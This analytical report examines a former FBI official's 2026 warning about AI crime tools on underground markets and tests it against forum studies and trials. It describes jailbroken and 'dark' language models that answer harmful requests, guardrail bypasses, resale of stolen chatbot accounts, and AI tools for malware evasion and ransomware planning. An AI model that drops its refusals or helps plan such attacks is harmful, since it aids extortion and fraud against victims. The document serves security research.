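# Cynthia Kaiser's 2026 warning about AI-powered ransomware tools on the dark web

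## The June 2026 warning and how ransomware crime works

On 2 June 2026 Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior cyber official at the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), warned that AI tools for crime had multiplied on underground markets within a few months. She was giving a half-hour keynote at Infosecurity Europe, a yearly computer security trade fair in London. EM360Tech's *A new cyber decade* listed the talk as "What the Dark Web is Showing Us About Evolving Ransomware Tradecraft". Her main evidence was a count of posts on crime forums and the messaging app Telegram. Posts mentioning such tools rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*.

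Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. The word is also used for extortion that relies on locked files, stolen data, or both.

Other speakers that week also discussed AI, but Kaiser's claim was more specific than most and easier to check. Computer Weekly's *Infosecurity Europe 2026* (2026) reported that Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told the same fair he had become less sceptical over the past year about how much AI matters for security.

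Kaiser had spent 20 years at the FBI. She was an intelligence analyst for nine of them, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. She joined the leadership of a cyber intelligence section in 2017, and in November 2022 she became a deputy assistant director of the cyber division, running its policy, intelligence and engagement branch. She also briefed senior White House officials on intelligence under two administrations and sat on the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major intrusions until the second Trump administration disbanded it in January 2025.

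In June 2025 she moved to the security company Halcyon, where she leads the Ransomware Research Center as a senior vice president. She was already thinking about some of what she later said in London. In CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official Cynthia Kaiser exits for Halcyon*, she observed that criminals were using AI more and that police action against the big gangs had left many smaller ones competing for the market.

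Halcyon sells protection against ransomware, so it gains when customers fear the threat. Kaiser's figures need the same checking as any vendor's, though her years at the FBI gave her a view of the crime that few outsiders have had.

### How an attack unfolds

*Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a white paper that the NCSC and Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) published in September 2023, describes how an attack usually unfolds. Criminals first gain access by scanning the internet for business machines with known flaws, trying common passwords on remote-login services, sending phishing emails, or buying passwords that other malware has harvested from infected computers. They seldom choose the victim beforehand. Most gather access in bulk and later search it for organisations that look able to pay.

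Most of these break-ins take little ingenuity. Attack code for a newly fixed flaw usually reaches the forums within a week of the fix, and many organisations take much longer to install the fix. In June 2023, four months after Microsoft released one set of fixes for its Exchange mail servers, about a tenth of the servers still lacked them. The two agencies judged that ordinary precautions, such as prompt updates and a second login step besides the password, would interrupt most ransomware attacks.

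Once inside, the intruder moves from machine to machine, looking for valuable data and the systems the business depends on. This stage is hard to spot because many of the programs criminals use are the same legitimate remote-management and security-testing tools that the victim's own technicians use. Attackers also go after backups. Stuart McKenzie of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, told the London fair that attackers increasingly try to destroy a victim's means of recovery.

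The intruder then copies data out of the network and, in the classic form of the crime, runs the ransomware, which encrypts the files so that only someone with the key can read them. Many victims learn of the break-in only at this point, when they find a demand for cryptocurrency with a short deadline. If they refuse, the gang may publish their data on a leak site, where it names victims to pressure them into paying. Some gangs also phone the victim or flood its website with traffic.

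Ransomware gangs now rely more on threatening to publish stolen files than on locking files. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly assessment of internet crime, attributes this to better preparation by companies, which cope more easily with losing data than with having it published. Some criminals no longer encrypt files at all. The NCSC and NCA found that gangs tend to lock the systems of manufacturers and logistics firms, which cannot operate without them, but tend only to threaten law firms and health services with publication of their data.

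### Who does which job

One person rarely does all of this, though it is possible in principle. Many ransomware developers offer their software as ransomware-as-a-service, which means other criminals, called affiliates, carry out the attacks and pay the developers a fee or a share of the ransom. An affiliate typically gets a web portal for generating a new copy of the ransomware for each victim, a channel for negotiating and space on the leak site.

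The attack on Royal Mail, the British postal company, shows how loose the tie between a ransomware group and its affiliates can be. The public blamed LockBit, the group whose software had locked the files. LockBit at first denied involvement, and changed its account only after working out which affiliate was responsible.

Affiliates do most of the work, and their share of the proceeds has grown. In 2023 the NCSC and NCA wrote that the groups supplying ransomware had until recently kept about 45% of each ransom. By 2025, according to Europol, affiliates of Qilin, one of the dominant groups, were keeping 80% to 85%. Not every gang recruits affiliates. Cl0p, for instance, is a closed group that writes its own malware and carries out its own attacks.

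Affiliates can also buy access to a company's network instead of breaking in themselves. The sellers, called initial access brokers, buy stolen passwords in bulk or scan for weak machines, test which ones still let them in, and look up each company's size and revenue. A stolen login usually costs less than $100 on a criminal marketplace, but brokers resell tested access to a promising company for thousands of dollars.

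In the last step, launderers turn cryptocurrency into money that criminals can spend. In June 2026 an international police operation shut down one laundering service, AudiA6. Investigators suspect that it laundered more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025 for clients including ransomware groups (Riehle, 2026, *Takedown of Major Cryptocurrency Laundering Service "AudiA6"*).

This market had made ransomware accessible to people of modest skill well before AI tools arrived. Tom Tugendhat, then Britain's security minister, wrote in his foreword to the 2023 white paper that ransomware-as-a-service had removed the need for advanced computing knowledge. The source code of Dharma, an older ransomware program, had been on offer for as little as $2,000, and in September 2025 LockBit opened its newest version to affiliates for about $500. So anyone who argues that AI lets beginners into the business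 has to show what it adds to what they could already buy. The most likely gap for AI to fill is the work inside the victim's network. Many criminals are not expert at this work, according to the white paper, and the affiliates' growing share of the ransom suggests that those who can do it are in demand.

### The dark web, crime forums and Telegram

Kaiser's title and most of the headlines used the term "dark web", which strictly means sites reachable only through anonymity networks such as Tor. Tor passes traffic through a chain of computers to hide who is visiting what. Many crime forums are on the ordinary web, where any browser can open them, although their owners may vet new members. A few, such as DarkForums, have both an ordinary site and a Tor one. Europol describes DarkForums as a successor to the better-known BreachForums.

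Telegram is a messaging app that anyone can install on a phone. It is neither a forum nor part of the dark web. Sellers use its channels to broadcast offers to thousands of subscribers and take orders through bots, which are automated accounts.

Kaiser's sample included more Telegram channels (77) than forums (20). The security company Flashpoint similarly found, in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, that criminal AI offers were concentrated on messaging platforms such as Telegram, followed by Reddit, GitHub and Pastebin, which are open websites with many lawful users.

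Criminals use these venues together. Trend Micro's *Bridging Divides, Transcending Borders* describes English-language forum advertisements that once gave full details and prices and now ask the buyer to finish the deal on Telegram. Kaiser similarly said in her keynote that sellers try out new tools on forums and pass the ones that work to Telegram for wider distribution, according to Computer Weekly's *The 'year of AI'* (2026). When police moved against AudiA6, they had to deal with ordinary websites, dark web sites and Telegram accounts at once, according to FDIC OIG, the inspector general's office of the US federal deposit insurer.

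"Underground markets" is therefore a better name than "dark web" for what Halcyon studied. The difference matters because a newcomer can come across most of these products without installing Tor.

### What the AI tools are

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. This lets it answer questions, translate, and write emails or computer code. Companies that offer these models add guardrails, which are training and filters that make the model refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way to get the model to answer those requests anyway.

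Even after a jailbreak, the provider of a commercial service can watch for abuse and close the user's account, because the model runs on the provider's computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and run the model on their own machines. Nobody outside can then monitor its use or switch it off, and a capable user can remove the guardrails altogether.

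An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot might explain to an intruder how to search a network for backups, while an agent with the right access could run the search and use the results to choose where to look next.

Security researchers use several names for large language models (LLMs) sold or shared for crime. "Dark LLM" is common, while Halcyon prefers "weaponized LLM". Either name may refer to a model retrained on malware or to a rebranded commercial chatbot with a built-in jailbreak.

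Kaiser's survey also covered goods other than language models, including cloned voices and fake video. Fraudsters use these to pass "know your customer" (KYC) checks, in which a bank or exchange verifies a customer's identity by asking for a document scan or a live selfie.

### Three claims in one headline

In its headline on the keynote, Computer Weekly announced an "influx of ransomware attacks" in 2026. But the article's reporting on AI was mostly about posts, prices and product features, and its figure for growth in attacks covered only small and medium-sized businesses, where attacks had risen 20% since 2023. The headline combined three claims that need different evidence.

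One claim is that criminals advertise more AI tools than they used to. Kaiser's numbers relate most directly to this claim, which a count of posts can support if the count is sound.

Another claim is that the tools work. The seller's own advertisement can't confirm this, so someone has to test the product or find traces of it in a real intrusion. The security company Rapid7, which has also studied this market, describes it as increasingly businesslike but still "unstable and hype-driven". Even a tool that works as advertised may give criminals nothing they could not get elsewhere for free.

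The most serious claim is that ransomware victims suffer more because of AI. Establishing this would require figures for attacks, payments and damage, as well as evidence that AI caused the change, and both are hard to get. Leak sites, a common source for victim counts, leave out those who paid to stay off them. Europol saw attacks rise steadily in 2025 and counted more than 120 active ransomware brands, but it attributed the spread of new brands to rivalry among criminals and the aftermath of police operations as well as to new technology.

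Ransomware could get worse even if none of the advertised dark LLMs sold, if experienced affiliates get good help from a mainstream chatbot or from an open-weight model on a rented server. Sales of dark LLMs could also grow rapidly with little effect on attacks if the products are worthless.

There are three positions in the dispute over Kaiser's warning. Kaiser argues that AI tools for crime are now so cheap and easy to find that almost anyone can take up cybercrime. A study of underground forums by researchers at the universities of Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde, which Strathclyde announced in 2026, found that most criminals lack the skills, time or resources to gain new abilities from AI. A third view is that mainstream models, open-weight models and AI agents matter more to criminals than anything sold on the dark web. Some of the evidence for this view comes from the security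 company ReliaQuest and Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

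## The case that AI crime tools are now cheap and open to anyone

Kaiser argues that a surge in advertised AI tools leads to a wave of clumsy attacks that wears out defenders. The early steps of her argument are based on what Halcyon saw in underground markets, while the later steps rely increasingly on inference.

Kaiser's team had already studied how criminals divide up the work of ransomware, and wanted to see what AI was adding. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the study covered 4,000 entries and included five specialised underground markets as well as Telegram channels and forums. There were about 39 times as many posts about AI tools in February 2026 as in December. Computer Weekly reported Kaiser as saying that the forums had hardly mentioned such tools before this year.

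Halcyon appears not to have published the study. *When the Attacker Never Sleeps* (Hayslip, 2026), a white paper on AI and ransomware that the company issued on 7 April, does not mention the count. Press reports of the keynote are therefore the only public account of the method, and they do not include the search terms or explain how reposts were handled. This limits what can be concluded from the numbers.

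Trellix, another security company, examined the same trade in the first half of 2026. Its *Weaponized AI* (2026) sets out seven findings from crime forums and Telegram, with prices and translated advertisements. Trellix did not count posts, so it can't confirm Halcyon's growth figure, but it does confirm that criminals were offering most of the kinds of goods Kaiser described. Its analysts said they could not check several of the sellers' claims. Like Halcyon, Trellix sells protection against the threats it writes about.

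### Four kinds of goods

Kaiser sorted the offers into four categories. The first is dark LLMs, which she said include systems built from scratch as well as retrained and jailbroken ones. She called WormGPT the market leader, but the name, which dates from 2023, is now a brand that several sellers use. Some of them take the money and deliver nothing, according to CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026). A Telegram channel presented as the official WormGPT channel has more than 15,000 members, but anyone can join out of curiosity, so it probably has far fewer paying customers.

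Trellix described two other chatbots of this kind. The seller of one claims to have trained it from scratch on unfiltered material, including dark web archives, and never to have trained it to refuse requests. It offers 50 free queries without registration and then costs from $8 a month. The other offers three free queries, and its operators have advertised it persistently in Russian-language Telegram channels. Trellix confirmed that both services were live but could not determine whether the first was a new model or whether the second was more than a public model with a jailbreak.

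A more ambitious product, APEX AI, plans attacks. The buyer enters a company's web domain, and the tool supposedly returns all the steps for deploying ransomware there, with the commands for each. In the seller's sample, the tool found a server exposing passwords for the victim's cloud account, a known flaw in its remote-access software, and a newly appointed security chief who might fall for a tailored email. A tool that could do this reliably would supply much of the expertise that inexperienced affiliates lack. Trellix saw buyers respond within a day of the advertisement but could not verify that the tool works as claimed.

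A seller who may be connected with APEX AI released a program that exploits a flaw in WinRAR, a common file-compression tool, and said that the AI had written it. Researchers had discovered the flaw in July 2025, and both state-linked hackers and ordinary criminals have exploited it, so the program shows at most that the AI could rework a known attack. The same seller charged $100 a month for the service and advertised that it could easily write small scripts, but that serious work needed a user who knew how to work with AI: "It's a tool, not a wizard." This admission counts against the view that anyone can now take up cybercrime, especially because the seller had an incentive to claim the opposite.

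Kaiser's second category is identity fraud. Besides beating KYC checks, criminals use cloned voices and fake video for business email compromise, in which a fraudster posing as an executive or supplier persuades an employee to send money. Kaiser said that current tools can clone a voice from only three seconds of speech. A deepfake video costs about $800, and some sellers run seasonal discounts. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a service for romance fraud whose seller promises to write the messages and generate pictures of a person who does not exist.

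Kaiser showed a product that, according to Infosecurity Magazine, "claims" a 92% success rate against KYC checks. Computer Weekly presented this sales claim as a fact about deepfakes in general, reporting that they succeed more than 90% of the time. Neither outlet described a test. Kaiser also said other criminals were apparently looking for pirated copies, which is better evidence that the product has some value, since people rarely pirate software with no reputation. But this is evidence of demand and doesn't establish the success rate.

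Trellix also described a less typical tool, a program that helps people cheat in job interviews. It listens to the interviewer, sends the question to an AI model and shows the answer on a part of the screen that video-call software does not share. Trellix warned that an attacker could use it to get hired and then steal from inside the company. The programmer had offered it only as a sample of past work, so this criminal use is Trellix's inference.

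The third category covers malware and the equipment around it. Kaiser's most striking example was an automated call centre that speaks more than 25 languages and adds office chatter and typing to reassure the person who picks up. She said its makers trained it on more than 150,000 calls. They charge up to $7 per thousand calls, less than a cent each, and claim it can handle 120 calls at once. Phone scams used to need a room full of people who spoke the victim's language. If the product is even moderately convincing, it is one of the clearer cases of AI replacing labour that criminals had to pay for. There is no record in the sources of anyone outside the business testing it.

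Other sellers in this category use AI to sort and move stolen data, or to disguise malware. Trellix followed a crypter, a service that repackages malware so that antivirus software fails to recognise it. The seller claims that AI makes every copy different and that most antivirus products miss them all. Trellix acknowledged that changing each copy is an old technique, and it did not report testing the claim. Over five weeks, it observed a working business, with updates, a public review and a dispute with a customer. The seller also reportedly turned away programs that the service could not disguise, which suggests an interest in keeping customers. Sophos collected similar advertisements for AI malware and also did not verify the capabilities they described.

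The fourth category, jailbroken and stolen AI services, is the largest and the cheapest, with stolen ChatGPT accounts starting at 10 cents. Trellix found a dealer running an automated service that buys stolen session cookies for Anthropic's Claude. These small files keep a browser logged in, and anyone who copies one can often use the account without a password. The dealer paid between $0.50 and $35, depending on the subscription and its remaining usage allowance. On another forum, sellers offered access to recent Anthropic and OpenAI models. A third business resold access at what it said was 65% below the official price and promised to add no filters of its own.

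Besides their price, these accounts appeal to criminals because the AI company's records point to the person whose login was stolen. But the buyer still faces the service's ordinary guardrails unless they also have a jailbreak. The biggest part of the market Kaiser described is therefore the sale of other people's subscriptions to mainstream products, which gives some support to the rival view that mainstream models matter more than dark LLMs. Her colleague Meredith Burkart drew no sharp line between the two when she told Axios in July that underground markets sold jailbroken versions of leading models alongside home-made ones.

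### Cheap to enter, hard to close

Kaiser argued from this inventory that the financial barrier to cybercrime has fallen to "virtually zero". Her main reason was the freemium model, in which the basic product is free and the seller charges for advanced functions. WormGPT's operators announced that their latest version would be free. A curious teenager can try such a tool without getting cryptocurrency or trusting a stranger with a payment, and some who try it will later buy the paid functions.

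The prices support Kaiser's claim for chatbots and stolen accounts, but less so for the products that seem most useful to a serious fraudster. A video at $800 is not a trivial expense, and Computer Weekly described hacking as open to "anyone with a reasonable budget". Three free queries, or even 50, would not get a beginner far into a company's network. Beginners could already get ransomware cheaply, so a free chatbot makes a large difference only to people kept out by the price or by having no one to explain things.

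Kaiser next describes how sales are automated. Bots on Telegram take orders, answer customers' questions and report on deliveries, so the channels work as "unmanned storefronts". This part of her case is mostly direct observation, since a researcher can watch a bot take an order. Automation lets one seller serve many buyers at once, at any hour. It also makes the number of shops a poor guide to the number of people running them.

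She then argued that the market is hard to shut down because sellers use several channels at once. If Telegram bans a channel, the forum thread is still there, and if police seize the forum, the seller's website is still up. Free versions keep circulating even when someone disrupts the paid one. "Each channel is a backup for the others," Kaiser said. Trellix found that buyers run APEX AI on their own machines, so they would keep a working copy if the seller disappeared.

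A spare Telegram channel keeps a seller in touch with buyers, but the seller still loses a stolen ChatGPT account when OpenAI closes it. Stolen accounts, the largest category of goods, therefore depend on a handful of companies that the sellers do not control, as does any dark LLM that is really a jailbroken commercial model. Sellers can replace closed accounts with newly stolen ones, and at 10 cents each they may not mind doing so often.

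Kaiser took the automated sales, free versions and tiered prices as signs of a sophisticated market. Trellix went further, concluding that the tools were "in active use" among criminals. Neither inference is unreasonable. Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026) points out that phishing became kits for hire and that ransomware-as-a-service replaced custom-made malware, and anyone who dismissed those markets early on would have been wrong. But a scammer can publish a similar price list without having a working tool, and the offers Trellix documented include no example of an attacker using one of the tools in an intrusion. Trellix was more careful elsewhere in the same document, where it wrote that not every buyer would carry out a sophisticated attack but that more people could now attempt one.

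### Criminals who rob each other

Kaiser told the London audience that the greatest danger to the market's operators was other criminals, not the police. Thieves had stolen login details from one of the WormGPT services and posted them on the forum that had first sold access to it. "Black hats are attacking each other," she said, using the trade's term for malicious hackers.

The security company SOCRadar describes a leak that is probably the same incident. On 10 February 2026 someone posted what they said was the full customer database of a site trading under the WormGPT name, with email addresses, payment data and subscription records for more than 19,000 users. If the database is genuine, it is better evidence of demand than advertisements are, because it records people who signed up. It would not show how many of them paid or whether any of them attacked anyone.

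The subscription may be cheap, but the leak shows that buying one is risky for a would-be criminal. The buyer gives an email address and perhaps a payment trail to an anonymous criminal, and both may become public, where investigators can read them. Experienced criminals know how to limit that risk, but the beginners whom Kaiser expects the market to attract are the least likely to know how. Theft of this kind could slow the market's growth, although the early ransomware trade also involved fraud and grew anyway.

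### Amateurs with bad tools

Kaiser's conclusion could hold even if many of the products are poor, because she does not expect the newcomers to be good at ransomware. She had made this part of the case before the London talk. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that at the RSAC security conference in San Francisco in March, she argued that AI would soon help novices far more than sophisticated groups. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Ransomware* (2026), an episode released on 8 April, she imagined a "wannabe" who tries to have AI run a whole attack, reasoning that a 5% success rate is better than zero. The 5% was an illustration, not a measurement, but the reasoning explains why someone might persist with a tool that fails nearly every time, provided that each attempt costs almost nothing.

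Professional criminals have less reason to hand an attack over to AI, because their existing methods are more reliable. Kaiser said the publicly known AI-run campaigns failed very often and relied on techniques that security software already recognises. She assumed that professional groups use AI much as legitimate businesses do, to be more productive. She saw the biggest gains in getting into networks, through better-tailored phishing, deepfakes and faster use of newly published flaws.

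She also doubted the popular explanation that AI is behind the speed of recent attacks, some of which now take less than an hour. She credited the gangs' practice and the spread of virtualisation, which lets one physical machine run many servers, so that an intruder who controls it can lock them all together. Her own company, Halcyon, was less cautious in a white paper issued a day earlier, which described several groups, including Qilin and Cl0p, as gathering victims at rates "indicative of AI-assisted operations". In it Hayslip also reported a prediction by Halcyon's researchers that AI would let inexperienced operators run complex attacks with minimal skill, whereas the amateurs Kaiser described mostly fail.

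Their failures can still be expensive. Her standard example is a small ransomware group whose code locked files but gave no one a way to unlock them, so a victim who paid would get nothing back. *Criminal wannabes even more dangerous than the pros, says ex-FBI cyber chief*, Lyons's interview with Kaiser for the technology news site The Register, identifies the group as Sicarii.

The headline calls amateurs more dangerous because their victims are less likely to get their files back. An established gang wants future victims to believe that paying works, so it has a reason to return the files. Sherrod DeGrippo, the podcast's host, said that gangs have traditionally done so about 80% of the time. Kaiser replied that someone who hopes to collect a little money and vanish has no reputation to protect, and may not be able to restore the files even if willing. An attack this incompetent is closer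 to vandalism than to extortion, because the victim can't recover the files by paying.

Sicarii is limited evidence for this claim. Kaiser told much the same story at RSAC and on the podcast, so the two accounts are one example. How much the group relied on AI is also partly her judgement, based on how its code looks. At RSAC she said the attackers had used AI for each task and chained the results together, but on the podcast she said they had "probably" tried to have AI write each step. Neither account links Sicarii to any product from the markets Halcyon studied. An ordinary coding assistant could have produced equally messy code, in which case the example is evidence about AI in general rather than dark web tools.

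The last step in the argument concerns fatigue among defenders. Large companies employ teams, known as security operations centres, to check the alerts their software raises and decide which are real. Kaiser accepted that low-grade AI attacks would not be hard to block, but she worried that the number of them would tire these teams while skilled groups kept up their own pressure. Analysts dealing with low-grade attacks have less attention for a more serious intrusion.

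This mechanism is plausible even if none of the tools is impressive, but it was a forecast. Kaiser said in March that "the volume is about to increase substantially," and reports of her talks include no figures for alerts, analysts' workloads or intrusions that a tired team missed. The harm from the extra volume depends on how much of it people have to handle, since attacks that software recognises and stops by itself take up very little of anyone's time.

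## The case that forum interest has not turned into new criminal ability

Kaiser expects AI to draw amateurs into ransomware and most of them to fail. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), academics at three British universities, searched the forums where such amateurs gather and found few signs that AI had given them new abilities. Their paper, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, covers three years of conversations about AI, with the first half of 2026 added later. It passed peer review for a workshop on the economics of information security in Berkeley, California, in June 2026, the same month as Kaiser's keynote.

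The researchers accept that criminals are curious about AI but doubt that this curiosity has changed what many of them can do. They told industry "don't panic yet" in the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. They saw a more immediate danger in companies and the public adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little effort or skill.

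### Two possible futures

The paper's title names two scenarios, the largest and smallest effects the researchers thought AI might have on the business of cybercrime. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name borrowed from Japanese science fiction, one person would supervise an automated gang of AI agents that did most of the jobs ransomware affiliates now leave to brokers, developers and launderers. The researchers thought even this version would need some human labour, because improvised tools are unreliable and police and technology companies keep changing their defences. The automated gangs would also fight each other for hacked machines, servers and customers.

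"Vibercrime" is the modest scenario, named after vibe coding, which means telling an AI model in ordinary language what a program should do and letting it write the code. In this scenario, coding assistants help a little, and the business stays much the same. Skilled programmers can maintain more projects, though they lose part of the gain checking the AI's code. More beginners enter the market and fill it with fragile products they don't understand.

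Kaiser's forecast is much closer to Vibercrime than to the Stand-Alone Complex, since her "wannabe" is more or less a vibercriminal. Neither she nor the researchers think AI has been turning novices into competent gangs, so their disagreement is narrower than the headlines suggest. They differ on whether enough clumsy newcomers are arriving to matter. In the version accepted for the workshop, the researchers concluded that even "bemoaning the rise of the Vibercriminal" might overstate the disruption so far.

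### How the researchers read the forums

Their material came from CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts copied from underground and dark web forums. Some of these forums cover hacking in general, while others specialise in stolen accounts, video game cheats, romance scams or tricks for raising a website's Google ranking.

The researchers searched the archive for product names and general terms such as "machine learning", and kept only threads started since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. Many of them may have had little to do with AI, because one matching post was enough to include a whole thread and the search terms included everyday words such as "model" and "prompt".

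The researchers used topic modelling, in which software groups similar texts. The software found 122 topics, and the researchers identified 11 as being about AI. None of the 11 had more than 100 threads in any month. These counts are probably too low, because the software left many threads outside any topic. It failed to place 43.7% of the threads on six boards that one forum had devoted to AI.

The researchers then read 3,203 threads closely. They chose 600 at random, with half of those spread across the topics. To pick the other 2,603, they used a language model on their own computers to search for talk of vibe coding and AI-assisted hacking. The model's picks were longer and more detailed than the random threads, but on their own they would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because they left out uses of AI that were far more common on the forums than those it was told to find.

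### What forum members did with AI

Forum members often discussed dark LLMs, which the researchers call "Dark AI". Until late 2024, developers advertised new ones on most of the major forums. Members asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, and posted chats showing that the bots would discuss illegal subjects, usually in very general terms. The researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had used one successfully, either to learn or to build a working tool. Many people who reviewed the models complained that the code they produced was useless without an expert to fix it.

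When they left the market, the self-described developers of one widely reported dark LLM wrote that their product was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could do as well with a publicly known jailbreak. The requests for free access fit Kaiser's account of the freemium model, but the threads rarely show anyone going from a free trial to a crime.

Ordinary coding assistants got better reviews. One member said he had tried ten scripts for collecting email from a server and none did what he wanted, but ChatGPT then wrote one that worked the first time. Most such successes came from people's legitimate jobs and hobbies. Members who had experimented with the tools said that users need to know what to ask for and how to spot mistakes, so the tools were most useful to people who could already program.

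Forum members often ridiculed attempts to write malware this way. When one member posted instructions for using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to disguise malware, another replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a threat analyst could finish the day's work in an hour. The researchers found no credible account of a language model discovering a new vulnerability or making malware harder to detect.

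Hacking contests offer measured results to compare with these opinions. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reported on a three-day contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Among elite teams, AI raised output by up to 4.1 times, while less skilled teams did worse. This fits what the forum members said. In another contest study, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), however, participants with little security expertise but a good command of AI achieved competitive scores. Using AI well may be becoming a separate skill, which a newcomer could have without having learned to hack.

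Adoption was strongest in schemes that earn very little per attempt and that criminals had already automated. Members used language models to fill websites with text for advertising income, to write e-books for sale, and to make social media bots behave less like bots. Detection systems look for repetition, and a language model can word every message differently. Users still did a lot of manual work, editing the text, adjusting the timing of posts and replacing banned accounts.

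Romance fraudsters were also keen to use AI. Some had it handle conversations with many victims at once, though one member warned that a complicated question soon revealed that the replies came from a machine. Another described answering victims in a cloned voice in real time and, in rare cases, making a deepfake video call.

AI was meanwhile hurting some of these businesses. Fraudsters complained that lonely people were turning to chatbots for company and that the rest had grown suspicious. Some argued that contact with a real person was now worth more. Spammers blamed Google's AI summaries for a fall in visitors. Income therefore did not rise as much as output, and many were producing more to make up for lower returns.

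The forums are less useful for judging Kaiser's claims about cloned executives and fake video calls. Members discussed such frauds against companies mostly as something they had read about in the news, and the researchers suspected that more professional operations were carrying them out elsewhere. Talk about AI may also be a poor guide to its use in the fraud itself, since *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of the dark web forum Dread, found almost no sign of AI at the stages where fraudsters carry out the scheme and collect the money.

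### Evidence that guardrails work

The researchers criticized many claims about AI, but they came to view guardrails favorably. Early jailbreaks of the mainstream chatbots had been easy to find. After late 2024, forum members grew frustrated because new methods were scarce and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many turned to open-weight models, where jailbreaks keep working. These models were generally slower and much less capable than the commercial ones, and they needed expensive hardware.

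A jailbreak that lasts a week may be enough for one person with one question, but it is a poor basis for a business that needs the model to answer every day. The researchers argued that this difficulty had helped to keep misuse from growing to an industrial scale. They also pointed to sellers who charged for fake nude pictures of real women. Few people would pay if every image generator made such pictures on request, so the price might be a rough measure of how well the guardrails work.

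Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found some of the same obstacles in a randomised trial for the research organisation RAND, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. In the trial, 157 people attempted hacking exercises, half of them with AI. Half of the AI users had at least one request refused, and 40% of those users needed three or more further attempts, which slowed them down.

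Most of the useful coding help on the forums, however, did not require a jailbreak. A request for a script that sorts email looks innocent, so a model has no reason to refuse it. The researchers also acknowledged that guardrails can't stop a motivated attacker. Cisco's Talos security team found more serious weaknesses when it studied records of AI sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers of all skill levels were getting help with attacks, mostly from closed commercial models, and easily bypassed the guardrails.

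### The first half of 2026

The original sample ended in the month when Halcyon's count of posts began, so it could not show whether there had been a surge. The researchers then extended it to 10 July 2026, adding 77,395 threads in seven months, for a total of 175,290. That was about four times the earlier monthly rate. Changes in what the archive collected could account for part of the rise, but on its face it supports Kaiser's impression that talk about AI had increased sharply.

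The researchers read 575 threads from the enlarged sample and found that Claude had become widely used for vibe coding, much as it had in legitimate software companies. Members mostly used it for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs, such as websites and administrative tools, and seldom for malware. Beginners complained that they still could not get useful results from it. More experienced members complained about projects that ran well at first but became impossible to maintain because nobody understood the code.

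AI agents had also appeared, mainly to do dull administrative work and run bots. Members increasingly discussed phone farms, racks of real handsets that make automated accounts look like separate people. There was new demand for AI-related services, such as removing the watermarks that mainstream models add to pictures.

Fake resale of AI accounts rose noticeably. Sellers took money for access to Claude, or for an upgrade to its more expensive plans, and delivered nothing. Kaiser's largest category of goods was jailbroken and stolen AI services, and these frauds are a reason not to count every such advertisement as a working account. They also suggest strong demand for real accounts, because swindlers choose to offer things that people want.

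Few members seemed to be getting rich. A typical poster announced a finished program built with AI, then complained that nobody would buy it. Prices for software work were falling, and some fraudsters mentioned taking low-paid manual jobs to supplement their income. The researchers described AI coding help as a new baseline, which gives no one an advantage once everybody has it. They worried more that programmers who lose legitimate jobs to AI might bring real expertise into crime.

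The extra data changed the researchers' account of how many criminals use AI. In the workshop version, they wrote that AI was mostly replacing older habits, such as copying code and looking up error messages. After adding the 2026 threads, they concluded that the underground had widely adopted vibe coding, but that only people who were already skilled used it effectively.

This later conclusion has a weaker basis than the earlier one. The language model had picked 548 of the 575 threads, so the researchers relied mainly on the kind of sample they had found misleading when used alone. The bias should have favoured stories of successful AI-assisted hacking, so their absence is stronger evidence. But the bias also makes the 2026 reading a poor guide to how common anything else was.

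### Why skill may never have been the main obstacle

The researchers explain these findings by arguing that a lack of programming skill never kept most people out of cybercrime. The forums have plenty of ready-made scripts and tools. Developers sell these while they work well and often give them away once defenders have caught up. A beginner can therefore use a script that others have tested instead of struggling for a long time with an AI model that may produce something similar.

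On this view, profitable operations differ from failed ones mostly in how well they are organised. Someone has to keep servers running, find customers, handle payments and stay ahead of the platforms that ban fake accounts. The researchers compare cybercrime to a collection of small technology start-ups, most of which copy each other and rarely invent anything. Making code easier to produce does little to help a business whose main problem is a lack of customers.

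The researchers also give a social reason. People learn cybercrime from each other, and many join a forum as much for company and status as for information. A dark LLM can explain hacking, but it doesn't provide company or status. The researchers thought the long threads about these models looked like a shared hobby, in which newcomers enjoy playing at being hackers. Some members resented it when forum owners added their own chatbots, and one wrote that "forums are inherently human."

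This argument fits spam and simple fraud better than ransomware, because no ready-made script supplies the judgement that an affiliate needs inside a victim's network. The researchers found almost no discussion of using AI for ransomware, so their evidence gives little basis for saying whether AI could supply that judgement.

The RAND trial came closer to testing this. Between September 2025 and January 2026, participants attempted three complete attack chains on practice systems. AI made no clear difference to whether they finished, and nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without it. On the easiest chain, however, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices, compared with 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues called this limited evidence, but it hints that AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts, contrary to the sceptical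 view.

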